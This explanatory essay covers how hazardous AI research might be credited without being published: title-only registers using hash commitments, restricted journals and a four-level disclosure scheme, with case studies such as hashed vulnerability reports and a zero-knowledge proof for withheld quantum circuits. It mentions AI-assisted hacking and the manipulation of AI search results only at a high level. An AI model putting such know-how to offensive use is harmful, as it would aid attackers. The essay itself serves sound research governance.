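# Publication norms for hazardous AI research: registering results without their details, restricted journals, and the incentives against both

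## What makes an AI result hazardous, and which parts of it can be withheld?

Publication norms are the habits and rules by which researchers decide what to make public about their work, when, and to whom. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) tend to publish almost everything quickly. Some results could help a reader cause serious harm, but the researchers who obtained them still need the recognition that publication brings. Two proposals aim to give researchers credit without making the details public. Under title-only registration, a public register would record only a result's title, authors and date. An infohazard journal would review and credit hazardous papers but let only vetted people read them. Whether either can work depends on what makes a result dangerous and which parts of the paper contain the dangerous information.

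### Information hazards and dual-use research

"Infohazard" is short for "information hazard", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it (*Information Hazards*, 2011). The definition is broad enough to cover both the genome of a lethal pathogen and the ending of a film. Calling something an infohazard does not imply that it should be withheld. Bostrom held that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater.

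Three of Bostrom's categories matter for research papers. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a well-prepared developer could work those out alone. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a powerful possibility that was already public, which helps an adversary with countless options see which ones are worth exploring. Two of Bostrom's other observations complicate any scheme of partial secrecy. Merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed in repeating it, and an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable.

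Dual-use research is the more official term. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) applies it to research conducted for legitimate purposes whose products can be used for good or harm. That describes much of science, so the policy adds a narrower class for the life sciences, "dual use research of concern". This class covers work likely to yield something that a person could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health or national security, among other things. "Likely" means that people with the relevant expertise see a non-trivial chance of this, not just a technical possibility.

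An executive order of May 2025 requires federal agencies to revise or replace the policy. In June 2026, the new version was still listed as pending on *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a web page of ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. For AI, the policy serves mostly as a model, because it governs research on biological agents and toxins and leaves computational work to voluntary guidance.

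### Misuse and acceleration

AI results can be hazardous in two ways. A *misuse hazard* arises when a result helps someone use an AI system to cause harm, for instance by showing how to get a model to assist with a biological attack or with breaking into computer networks. An *acceleration hazard* arises when a result, such as a better training method, makes AI systems in general more capable or cheaper to build. Nobody needs to misuse the method, because the feared harm comes later, from the more powerful systems that many developers build with its help.

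Bostrom's typology covers both misuse and acceleration, but it divides hazards differently. He separated adversarial risks, in which information strengthens a particular enemy or competitor, from development hazards, in which progress in a field produces capabilities with bad consequences regardless of who the rivals are. He counted technology that lends itself to abuse by all sorts of people as a development hazard, so that category would include much of what AI researchers call misuse. He admitted that the distinction is somewhat vague. He illustrated acceleration with a military example, in which a country that is already far ahead keeps inventing new weapons. It may not extend its lead, because its rivals copy each generation, and may only bring both sides sooner to weapons that make war more destructive.

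Both concerns, misuse and acceleration, appear in recent texts. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists "dual-use and recursive risks" as possible grounds for limiting open science, where "recursive" refers to AI that improves AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses acceleration by discussing how states could check compliance with an agreement meant to stop AI capabilities from improving. One mechanism would require high-risk organisations and researchers to submit their results to a verification authority before publication. The authority would assess whether the work counts as restricted research, which is separate from whether a criminal could use it.

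People who fear misuse often dismiss acceleration, and vice versa. Those who fear misuse want to know who would use a result, with what skills and for what purpose. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) covers only techniques that were feasible at the time, not speculative future applications, even though it includes artificial general intelligence among its sensitive areas. Acceleration is hard to assess this way because it has no culprit, its harm lies in the future, and one paper seldom makes the difference.

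Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, described a "slow drip problem", in which research advances so gradually that nobody can say where the dangerous part begins. They also described a "composition problem", in which two papers that are harmless separately become dangerous together. They were writing about misuse, but both problems are worse when the hazard is that a result speeds up AI development. Even *Verifying Restrictions* concedes that the field has no strong basis for predicting how inputs to AI development will affect what later models can do. A sceptic could therefore argue that the label "hazardous" applies either to no machine learning research or to all of it.

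People who expect much more powerful systems within a few years tend to see a single recipe for misuse as a limited problem that developers may be able to patch, whereas a general advance stays available permanently and makes later misuse easier. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) suspected that much of the disagreement over openness comes from such beliefs about the future, along with beliefs about the size of the risks and whether restriction works. They offered this as a hypothesis and had no survey to support it, but it is plausible, because people with the same values will worry about different papers if their forecasts differ.

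The doubts about acceleration matter more for publication rules than the doubts about misuse, because an editor or registrar must judge one paper at a time. A single paper can contain a complete recipe for misuse, while an acceleration hazard usually builds up across many. Expert AI developers are also the people best able to exploit a general advance, and they are the readers an infohazard journal would most naturally admit. Some results pose both hazards. For example, a training method that makes a model better at writing software will probably make it better at attacking software too.

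### The layers of a publication

Authors can choose how much of a result to reveal. Hagendorff ranked eight levels of availability, from least to most: the idea alone, a concept paper, pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. He argued that the fewer details authors share, the more expertise an outsider needs to reproduce the work. Registers and journals need finer divisions at the end of the scale where little is shared. The table below applies these divisions to a harmless, invented paper in which two researchers teach a computer to judge whether bread dough has risen long enough.

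| Layer | In the invented paper | What a reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Two named researchers obtained a result by 3 March | There is something worth claiming; their earlier work on food photography hints at the subject |
| Title | "Judging the readiness of bread dough from one photograph" | The task is possible, and one photograph is enough |
| Abstract | A small image model matches professional bakers by using the texture of the surface, not the height of the dough | Where to look, and which obvious approach to skip |
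| Findings | The model agrees with a panel of bakers on 91 of 100 wheat loaves but only 55 of 100 rye loaves | Whether copying is worth the trouble, and where it will fail |
| Method | Light the dough from the side; show the model pairs of photographs ten minutes apart and train it to pick the later one | A competent engineer can rebuild the system in a few weeks with new photographs |
| Code | The training program with all its settings | The weeks shrink to days |
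| Data | 12,000 labelled photographs | The most laborious step disappears |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced, in effect the finished model | Anyone who can run a program can judge dough tonight |

What to withhold depends on which readers one is worried about, because each level of detail helps different people. A rival laboratory with its own camera and dough learns the decisive trick from the abstract, while a home baker learns nothing usable until the weights are out, and even then may need somebody to turn them into an app. Ovadya and Whittlestone also link the form of a hazard to the skill of the adversary. Ready-to-run software (a "product hazard") helps people with minimal technical ability. Detailed data or code helps people who have some ability but no access to high-quality researchers. Publicity about a new technology (an "attention hazard") helps people who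 had not realised it could serve their aims.

Which layer is most open to misuse can also vary. Hagendorff ranked source code as more open to misuse than a trained model. For large language models the reverse is more plausible, because training one from its code takes enormous computing power and running the finished weights takes far less. In biology, a dataset alone may be dangerous.

Some researchers already publish only part of their work. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts can sway the answers of AI search engines, reports its measurements but withholds the templates and tools that would make manipulation easier. Its stated reason is that manipulators can already buy such know-how, while defenders need the measurements. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents for offensive hacking. Half released their source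 code or prompts, and these papers acknowledged dual use more often than the rest (19 of 27 against 12 of 27). Withholding is thus a poor sign of caution. As Whittlestone and Ovadya observed, researchers often leave out models, data or code for practical and commercial reasons.

Withholding the method would meet more resistance than withholding code. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, respondents thought that authors should almost always share results and descriptions of methods, including detailed ones. Registering results without their details and publishing in restricted journals would both hide from the public what these researchers most expected to see. The survey predates the current generation of models, and opinion may have changed since.

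### What, when, to whom, and who decides

Choosing what to release is only one of the decisions involved. Whittlestone and Ovadya asked the AI community five questions: what options exist for releasing research, under what circumstances to use each, what process should govern the decision, who should take part in it, and who should manage and fund the whole arrangement. They grouped the options by what is released, when, and to whom.

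Their companion paper on synthetic media lists the options in detail. Authors can publish at once, set a later date, reassess the risk every few months, or wait for an event such as someone else's replication. They can also release progressively stronger versions, which is called staged release, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. They can share the work with the public, with people whose requests they approve case by case, or with an informal community of trusted research groups. A more formal variant assigns safety levels, and a person or organisation that passes an audit for a level may see all material at that level. Any arrangement that gives withheld material to approved people under agreed conditions is a form of controlled access.

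Title-only registration gives everyone very little of a paper's content, while an infohazard journal gives a few readers all of it. Either could open its contents to everyone after some years, but neither idea specifies when that should happen or who decides which papers to include.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the possibility of assessing risks before publication in areas of special concern, to determine how open a result should be, while insisting that there are good reasons to favour openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established institutions to make such assessments for AI, partly because a laboratory that decides alone could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself. They pointed to biology, where specialist organisations classify the risk of microorganisms, and to computer security, where dedicated bodies manage the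 disclosure of flaws.

### Preprint first, review later

Authors usually answer all of these questions themselves when they upload a paper. AI papers typically appear first as preprints, which are papers posted publicly before, or without, peer review. The main repository is arXiv, which dates from 1991. According to *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), it holds more than 3 million submissions, and computer science supplies the largest share of new ones each month.

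In *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv explains that its moderators quickly check a submission's subject area and scholarly character. If it looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes online. Preprint servers typically take a few days to do this. No one has to check the paper for security risks before it becomes public. Conference reviewers, who judge whether the work is sound and new, often finish much later. Some conferences also consult ethics advisers, but by the time an adviser objects, the paper may already be available for anyone to download. The Decoder reported that arXiv tightened its computer science rules in October 2025 because AI tools were producing review and position papers in bulk, and that the change did not affect regular research papers.

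Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction about preprinting. Nine described it as a community norm. Several had switched from posting papers after acceptance to posting them after submission. One participant linked the shift to ACL, the main conference in language processing, which had dropped a rule against posting or publicising a paper in the period before submission. Motives included visibility and the fear that a competitor would publish first, because a preprint's date stamp secures credit for being first. Interviews with 15 volunteers cannot establish how common preprinting is, and two of them had never posted a preprint.

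Computer security has better data. *TopVenues* (2026) matched papers from four leading security conferences in 2024 and 2025 with their preprints and found that the preprints appeared a median of 154 days before the conference. A quarter appeared less than 47 days ahead, and a tenth more than 442 days ahead. The median overstates how long the papers were public without review, because reviewers finish some time before a conference opens.

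Biology screens its preprints somewhat more thoroughly. Its main preprint server, bioRxiv (2022), described screening papers in two stages before posting them, with volunteer senior scientists handling the second. BioPharma-Reporter's *Transparency versus security* (2022) reports that major servers had also pledged not to post pathogen studies that could cause harm, though they relaxed this somewhat during the COVID-19 pandemic. Systematic checks of posted preprints came late. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened about 52,000 bioRxiv preprints for dual-use research of concern and presented their analysis as the first of its kind on open preprint servers.

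Authors who change their minds after posting a preprint can do little about it. Preprint repositories generally preserve submissions permanently, as Zhou and colleagues note, and arXiv keeps the original version even when an author withdraws the paper.

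## How would registering a result by its title alone work?

One sentence of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* contains an early version of the idea. If restricted publication became common in AI, coordinating institutions could withhold a paper until there were safety measures or a secure way to deploy the work. The researchers would keep their priority (recognition for being first) and gain credit in the meantime. The model was computer security, where researchers and software vendors negotiate how long a flaw stays secret. The sentence does not mention a register or titles, or explain how anyone could recognise a claim to a paper that the public has not read.

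### From deposit to release

A register of titles could work in five steps. The invented paper on bread dough, which had its result by 3 March, can stand in for a hazardous one.

1. Deposit: the authors fix one exact version of the paper. They give the register a sealed copy, or they keep the paper and hand over only a short code computed from it.
2. Timestamp: the register records the date of receipt in a way that nobody can quietly change later, for example by publishing each day's entries in several places.
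3. Public entry: anyone can look up the title ("Judging the readiness of bread dough"), the two names and the date. Computer security has something similar in the numbers that it reserves for flaws before describing them.
4. Review date: the entry gives a day, perhaps a year later, on which someone must decide whether the reasons for withholding still hold.
5. Release: the paper becomes public, readers compare it with the deposit, and the authors' claim counts from 3 March. If the reviewer still thinks the paper hazardous, the entry stays closed and gets a new review date.

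A register that stores the papers can release them even if the authors lose the file, lose interest or die, but a thief who broke in would get every hazardous paper at once. Storing only codes removes that risk but leaves the register dependent on the authors to produce the paper when the time comes.

Encryption offers a middle option. Protocol Labs' *A dead man’s full-yet-responsible-disclosure system* (2022), a conference talk, presented a free tool for "timelock" encryption. The author encrypts a document so that nobody can read it before a chosen date, when it opens without further action by the author. The scheme relies on a network of independent organisations that jointly publish fresh random values. Nobody can postpone the date, even if a reviewer decides in the final week that the paper is still dangerous. Timelock encryption therefore suits a software flaw with a repair deadline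 better than a result that may stay hazardous for an unknown number of years.

A fixed review date can also come too late. In *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, Bellovin (2011) described discovering an attack on the internet's naming system some 20 years earlier. He shared the paper only with trusted colleagues and with CERT, an organisation that coordinates responses to security problems, and published it only after the attack turned up in use. He never learned whether somebody had leaked the paper, stolen it or found the attack independently. He concluded that he had been wrong to hold it back, because the delay had mainly hindered countermeasures. A register would therefore need a rule that evidence of a leak or rediscovery triggers an immediate review.

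### What the silence of 1940 revealed

Bostrom's point that concealment can tip off an adversary has a wartime example. In 1940, American physicists decided to stop publishing papers on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, inferred that the Americans and British were working on a bomb, and mentioned the missing papers in a letter to Stalin. Bellovin, a computer scientist drawing on historical research, considers this arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to proceed. The physicists may have protected important details, but they revealed what Bellovin calls the "high-order bit", that the area was promising enough to investigate in the middle of a war.

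A register would avoid a sudden gap of this kind, because entries would keep appearing. But each entry would make public what Flyorov had to work out, along with names and a date. Someone who counted the entries in each subfield could also see where hazardous results were accumulating. A single entry would reveal less if researchers routinely registered harmless results as well, but they would then have to delay work that needs no delay. Few are likely to do that in a field where most people post a paper as soon as they can.

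### What a hash commitment hides and what it binds

The short code in the first step is a hash. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, usually a few dozen characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one comma gives a completely different code. An author who publishes the code while keeping the file private has made a hash commitment.

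The commitment hides the file's contents, because nobody knows a practical way to work them out from the code. It also keeps the author from changing the file later, because nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same code. When the dough researchers release their paper, readers run the hash function on it and compare the result with the entry of 3 March. If the codes match, the researchers have not replaced the paper they registered with a better one.

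A hash doesn't hide contents that are easy to guess. If someone publishes the hash of a four-digit number, an ordinary computer can hash all 10,000 possibilities in well under a second and find the match. A full paper is much harder to guess, but a rival who has seen a draft may lack only one number from the final version, and could test candidates for it in the same way.

The author can fix this by adding a long random value before hashing. If *m* is the document and *r* the random value, the author publishes *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is the hash function, and keeps *r* and *m* secret until release. With 256 random bits, someone guessing the four-digit number would have to try up to 10,000 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations, where 2²⁵⁶ is a 78-digit number. On release, the author publishes *r* with the paper so others can repeat the calculation.

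People often call the added value a salt, after a similar technique for storing passwords, but a password salt does not have to be secret. The difference matters in *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), which applies hashing to tests of what AI models know about dangerous subjects. An ordinary benchmark publishes its questions and correct answers, and on a subject such as bioterrorism the answers would amount to a handbook. In Bricman's scheme, experts write questions with short, exact answers and send an auditor the questions and the hashed answers. The auditor circulates the questions among the other experts, who hash their own answers, and keeps only those for which enough experts gave the same hash. The auditor never sees an answer in plain text. Developers can then hash their model's answers and count the matches.

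For this to work, anybody must be able to test an answer, so the salt cannot be secret. Bricman uses the question itself as the salt, which stops attackers from using one prepared table of hashes on every question but does not stop them from guessing. A deliberately slow hash function limits them to about one guess a minute on one core of a consumer processor. At that speed, an attacker could find a four-digit answer within a week and a yes-or-no answer within two minutes. Bricman concedes that a language model could shorten the search by ranking the most likely answers first. A register can avoid this weakness by keeping the salt secret, since nobody has to test anything before the release.

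A hash commitment establishes only that whoever published the code had the file by that date. The date comes from the place of publication, not from the code, and is only as reliable as that place. The commitment does not show that the depositor wrote the paper or that anything in it is true.

### Anthropic's hashes for unpatched flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic used hash commitments for findings that it could not yet describe. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the company's new language model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them, so publishing details would have helped attackers. Instead, the post listed 15 hashes under seven headings such as "Lock screen bypass on smart phone". Each hash stood for a written report or for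 code demonstrating a flaw.

Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once its disclosure process was complete, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. On 17 July, 101 days after publication, the post still showed the hashes, which was within the limit.

The list comes close to a title-only register, since its headings serve as titles and the post has named authors and a date. But it has no independent registrar. Anthropic holds the documents and runs the website, and the 135 days start when Anthropic reports a flaw, but the hash does not contain that date.

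According to a footnote in the post, a commitment proves nothing about what the files contain, and they "could be empty". The 15 documents also cover a tiny part of the thousands of flaws that the company claimed. Support for the larger claim came from contractors hired by Anthropic, who reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. They were not independent of the company, but they could judge whether a flaw was real, which the hashes could not show.

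### Proving a claim without revealing why it is true

A zero-knowledge proof covers part of what a hash leaves out. It lets anyone check that a statement about hidden information is true without learning anything else about that information. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), an article by the computer security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and prints 5. The proof shows that somebody ran exactly this program and got 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. If the program tests a secret design instead, the same kind of proof shows that the design passed.

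Google's quantum computing group applied this approach in March 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and many other systems. The group had found much more efficient circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, for the attack. It had published such circuits in full before, but withheld these so that attackers could not use them as blueprints.

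Babbush and colleagues still wanted to publish the estimate, because people who think an attack is further off than it is may delay replacing the vulnerable cryptography. They also worried that an estimate without evidence would look unscientific and could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. Babbush and Neven (2026) said in Google's public statement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that the company had engaged with the US government about the disclosure, and they urged other research teams to do the same.

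A public program took the secret circuit as input and computed the circuit's hash, which Google published. The program generated 9,024 test problems from the circuit's own contents, so the researchers could not pick easy ones. It then simulated the circuit on every problem, checked each answer and counted the operations and memory used. The zero-knowledge proof shows that this program finished without finding an error and that the counts stayed below the published limits.

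Passing the tests is strong evidence that the circuit works. A circuit that gave wrong answers to more than 1% of all possible problems would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance, or about 2⁻¹³⁰, of passing 9,024 independent tests. The researchers could not feasibly have kept making small changes to a bad circuit, each producing new test problems, until one version passed by luck, because this would take too many attempts.

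The proof covers only one step, which the attack repeats many times. Readers can use published methods to calculate from that step the computing resources needed for the whole attack. The paper's other headline claims, that the attack would take minutes and need fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), rest on assumptions about future hardware that this kind of proof cannot verify. Babbush and colleagues also acknowledged that the statement they proved revealed two features of their method. They accepted this because both features were common in earlier work and would not surprise specialists.

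### How long Google's secret lasted

The first problem was programming errors in the checking program, which Trail of Bits found only because Google had published the program. The firm produced a forged proof that Google's original verification code accepted. The forged result appeared to beat Google's circuits on every measure, without using the most resource-intensive type of operation at all. Google's scientific claims did not depend on the errors, and according to the paper's public record, Babbush and colleagues fixed the problem in a revision of 15 April, about two weeks after the first version. During those two weeks, a proof that passed verification was weaker evidence than readers had reason to think. Trail of Bits said that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers.

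In the revision, Babbush and colleagues also changed how they computed the hashes, so the same circuits produced different hashes and readers needed the old software to check the original ones. A register would therefore have to record exactly which file its depositors hashed and how. The proof system also relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, so a large enough quantum computer could forge the proof, which may then stop being good evidence for a result that stays closed for decades.

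The secret lasted two months. On 1 June, in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) congratulated a French researcher on matching the withheld circuits. Gidney is a co-author of the Google paper and had found the original improvement about a year earlier. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes an open design that needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations.

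*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 participants in a later open contest, working with AI agents, had cut the score of a public circuit for the same step to just over 50% below Google's by 26 July. The score is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of resource-intensive operations. Long and colleagues call the comparison contextual because the contest set a somewhat easier task than the real attack requires. A version they adapted to the attack still scored about a third below Google's. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both this paper and the one that withheld the circuits.

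Gidney had not expected the secret to survive the year. Four months before the announcement his team had published a technique for another problem that also made the secret circuits cheaper, and Schrottenloher, he wrote, had read the earlier papers and "put two and two together". He gave three general reasons why announcing a withheld result is a poor way to protect it:

- The announcement draws attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and publicity could greatly increase the number of people working on the problem. He named one open challenge as a direct consequence of the paper.
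- Knowing that a solution exists helps others to find it, as Bostrom also observed.
- The announcement identifies the people who know the secret, and someone could threaten or hurt them to get it.

His conclusion was "We should just publish openly."

All three reasons apply to a register of titles, which announces the same things with less evidence. But the circuits were hard to keep secret, because the team's own papers contained the main ideas and anyone with a computer could score a new attempt automatically. A discovery that took a year of expensive training runs might stay secret longer. The case also doesn't show how soon others would have found the circuits if Google had said nothing.

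The credit for the result held up better than its secrecy. In his abstract, Schrottenloher attributes the improvement to Babbush and colleagues and presents his own design as giving similar results, and Long and colleagues set out to beat Google's figures. So researchers can win recognition for a result they have not shown to anyone. They may receive less of it over time, because, as Trail of Bits observed, the most cited and influential papers are usually those that help others replicate the work. People who want to improve the circuits now start from the open designs.

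How far this would carry over to AI depends on whether a program can check the claim. The dough researchers could in principle prove that a secret model agrees with the bakers' labels on 91 of 100 photographs, but not that the bakers were competent or that the photographs showed real loaves. No program can check the claim that a result is dangerous enough to withhold. Generating such proofs also takes a lot of computation, because the prover has to account for every step the model performs, and a large AI model performs an enormous number of them.

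### Vague titles, empty claims and blocked rivals

Authors who register a hazardous result have to choose a title that hides the idea without being too vague. The dough paper's full title, which mentions the single photograph, reveals too much. "A result about bread" hides the idea, but its authors could later say that it anticipated almost any discovery in baking. A hash limits this, because the authors can claim only what the deposited paper contains. Until the paper is released, though, a hiring committee sees only the vague title and has no reason to be impressed.

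A sensible compromise is for the title to name the problem and leave out the answer. Most of Anthropic's headings do this. For example, "Lock screen bypass on smart phone" gives the type of flaw but not the maker of the phone. "Linux kernel logic bug" reveals more, since it names the software. Babbush and colleagues' test for the two features they disclosed was whether a specialist would find them surprising, and the same test would work for titles. It is harder to apply in a new field, where specialists do not yet agree on what is obvious, and how much a title helps an attacker will vary by result.

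Registration also invites a form of cheating that hashes cannot detect. A researcher who does not know which of ten explanations is correct could deposit ten papers, each arguing for a different one, and open only the paper that turns out to be right. The register could counter this by showing how many entries each author has left unopened, and by requiring authors to open every entry or publicly abandon it by a final date. An author with one success and nine abandoned claims would look less prescient. The same deadline would expose authors who had registered an empty file, but possibly years after the entry had helped them get a job or a grant. Catching them earlier would require someone to read the paper in confidence, which would make the register more like a journal.

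Researchers might also register a half-finished idea to claim a subject before their rivals. Someone who then spent two years on the same problem and published in full could find that an unopened entry had an earlier date. That risk gives everyone a reason to register early, which in hazardous fields means announcing more results sooner. Gidney, for example, could have claimed a date about ten months before his team's paper came out, but rivals would have had those ten months to look for what he had found.

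A register could reduce this incentive by treating an entry only as evidence of a date. Independent discoverers would get credit for their work and for making it public. The earlier researchers would get credit for priority only if their deposited paper contained the complete result. Disputes would remain, because two papers seldom contain exactly the same thing, and someone would have to compare them.

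The most cautious entry would contain only a hash and a date, with the title and the authors' names inside the sealed document. Rivals would learn nothing about the subject, and nobody could identify the people who knew the secret. The authors could still prove priority when the paper came out, but until then they would have nothing to put on a CV.

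## Who would review a paper that the public cannot read?

A register can show that two researchers had a certain file on 3 March, but not that anything in the file is correct. An infohazard journal would also have a few people study the whole paper in confidence and put their judgement on record. A hiring committee that sees only the title would then at least know that competent people had found the result sound.

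### What the journal would need

The editors of a restricted journal must find reviewers who know the subject and whom they can trust with it. Manuscripts, reviews and letters need secure storage, because a reviewer's report on a method usually describes the method. After accepting a paper, the journal needs rules on who may apply to read it, who checks applicants, whether readers may keep a copy, and what happens if they pass it on. Biologists have tried this kind of controlled access for some protein-design data. The public needs a record of what the journal holds and why it stays closed, and anyone who objects must be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

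A precedent in cybersecurity is the peer-reviewed *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, which NITRD, the US government's programme for coordinating computing research, announced for work that could not be public. Until then, according to NITRD, such authors had "no widely-recognized, high-quality and secure venue". A government can find reviewers more easily because many people who do secret research for it already hold security clearances. Most AI researchers do not, and they work in many countries.

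AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, got its own journal in 2026, but the Alignment Journal is for open research. It began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its statement of scope and rules contains no policy on hazardous submissions. A withheld paper would be ineligible because authors must already have posted a preprint under their own names in one of five public repositories. The only exceptions are for types of paper that the repository does not take.

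The Alignment Journal's first announcement contains the nearest thing to a hazard policy, a promise to maintain an ethics review for "demonstrable, immediate harms". The founders did not want to rely too heavily on their ability to judge a paper's long-term effects. The review could therefore catch a paper that gives instructions for misuse, but it is unlikely to catch one that poses the hazard of accelerating AI development. The journal is more likely to receive the second kind, because it asks for principled work on how AI systems learn and generalise and turns away attack and defence results that do not engage with theory.

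The Alignment Journal plans to publish a "reviewer abstract" with each accepted paper, in which a reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience, and may sign it. This would suit a restricted journal well, because a named expert could state publicly how well the evidence supports a closed paper's claim without describing the method. That assessment would help the authors' careers more than a public title alone.

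### Four levels of disclosure

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out the most complete recent proposal for deciding what to withhold and who is responsible for the decision. Journals, funders and laboratories could apply its eight principles, the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA), to research that makes claims about safety. The first principle is openness, with documented exceptions for information hazards. The exceptions follow a four-level scale, which the table applies to the invented paper on bread dough.

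| Level | What the authors release | In the dough paper |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation procedure and overall results | Everything |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without the parts that would give a reader the capability | The test results, but not the lighting or the training method |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders under agreed terms | Two approved laboratories also receive the trained model |
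| L3, delayed release | A notice that a restriction exists and why; the material follows once the risk falls or safeguards exist | A notice now, the paper later |

An infohazard journal would work at L2. Title-only registration comes close to L3, although L3 also requires a reason. L2 determines who may read a paper and L3 determines when, so the levels don't form a single scale from open to closed, despite their numbering. A hazardous paper may need both, with access for vetted readers now and for everybody else later.

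The ladder is meant to separate the evidence for a claim from the capability the work confers. Navaie compares this with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side-effect data but not how to synthesise the drug. The separation works for a paper claiming that a safeguard stops most attacks, because the authors can publish the success rate and withhold the attacks. It works less well when the discovery itself is the hazard because, as Gidney warned, evidence of success encourages others to look for the same discovery.

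### The committee, the log and the appeal

Under ECAISA, each decision to restrict material goes to a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer independent of the study, and an outside expert in the subject. Where the knowledge is proprietary, a company may substitute its own safety team for the outside expert, but it must still name an external reviewer if the paper claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For claims that will be used to justify deploying a system or making policy, Navaie requires a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve research on human subjects.

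The committee completes and signs a template with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect;
3. whether redaction, aggregated figures or controlled access would reduce the danger;
4. which disclosure level applies;
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

If any part is missing, that alone is a reason to refuse the restriction. The burden of proof thus falls on whoever wants secrecy.

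A public log then records the disclosure level, the date for reconsidering it, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the committee members. For the dough paper, the entry might read "L2; reconsider on 3 March next year; training method and model weights withheld", followed by three names. In a later passage, Navaie says the log also records the reason for the restriction and who has access.

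Navaie wants reviewers to sign their names because people whose reputations are at stake will reason more carefully than an anonymous institution, and because critics will know whom to challenge. But readers may be able to guess the paper's subject by looking up the reviewers' specialities. Signing also exposes reviewers to the danger Gidney saw for authors, because it identifies them as people who know the secret.

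The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection, so that outsiders can check for bias. But for papers refused as hazardous, detailed reasons would show readers which hazardous ideas are promising. ECAISA's shorter entry is the safer compromise, provided that the stated reason stays general.

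Critics can challenge a restriction on the grounds that it is too broad or the threat model does not support it, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the date for reconsideration has passed. A second committee then reviews the decision. At least half of its members took no part in the first review, but the rest may be defending their own work. The challenger will probably have to argue against the threat model without having read it.

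Two other gaps matter more for a journal. The procedure begins only when somebody proposes a restriction, so a paper whose authors see no danger in it never reaches the committee. Nor can anybody appeal because a paper is too open. Navaie also scales the safeguards to how much others will rely on a claim, not to how dangerous the material is. An exploratory paper containing a complete recipe for misuse would fall into the lowest tier, where a company could fill all three committee seats with its own employees. An infohazard journal could close both gaps by screening every submission and choosing the committee itself.

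### What Navaie tested

The paper's evidence is about the state of safety research, not the committee. Navaie registered a plan to have two people code each of at least 30 alignment papers, and has so far reported a pilot of ten that Navaie coded alone. One of the ten met the standard for transparency and disclosure. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth.

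With ten papers, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 40% for disclosure and zero to 28% for independent verification. Navaie argues that even 28% would show that outside verification is uncommon. That holds only if the ten papers represent the field and the single coder judged them correctly. The measure also misses checks made after a paper came out, because they could not be cited in it.

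Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the code's principles. A second person scored three of them and agreed with Navaie on 83% of 24 scores, which suggests that other people can use the scoring scheme. Navaie reports that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages for three of the four groups are between 0.75 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. A score of 1 means strong checks by the researchers' own team and none by outsiders. Navaie calls ECAISA a well-specified proposal, not "a validated intervention", and plans a trial with a journal, funder or laboratory.

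### Who is both expert and trusted?

There may be only a dozen people who can judge a paper on a narrow and dangerous subject. Some of them will be the authors' friends or rivals, and vetting shrinks the pool further.

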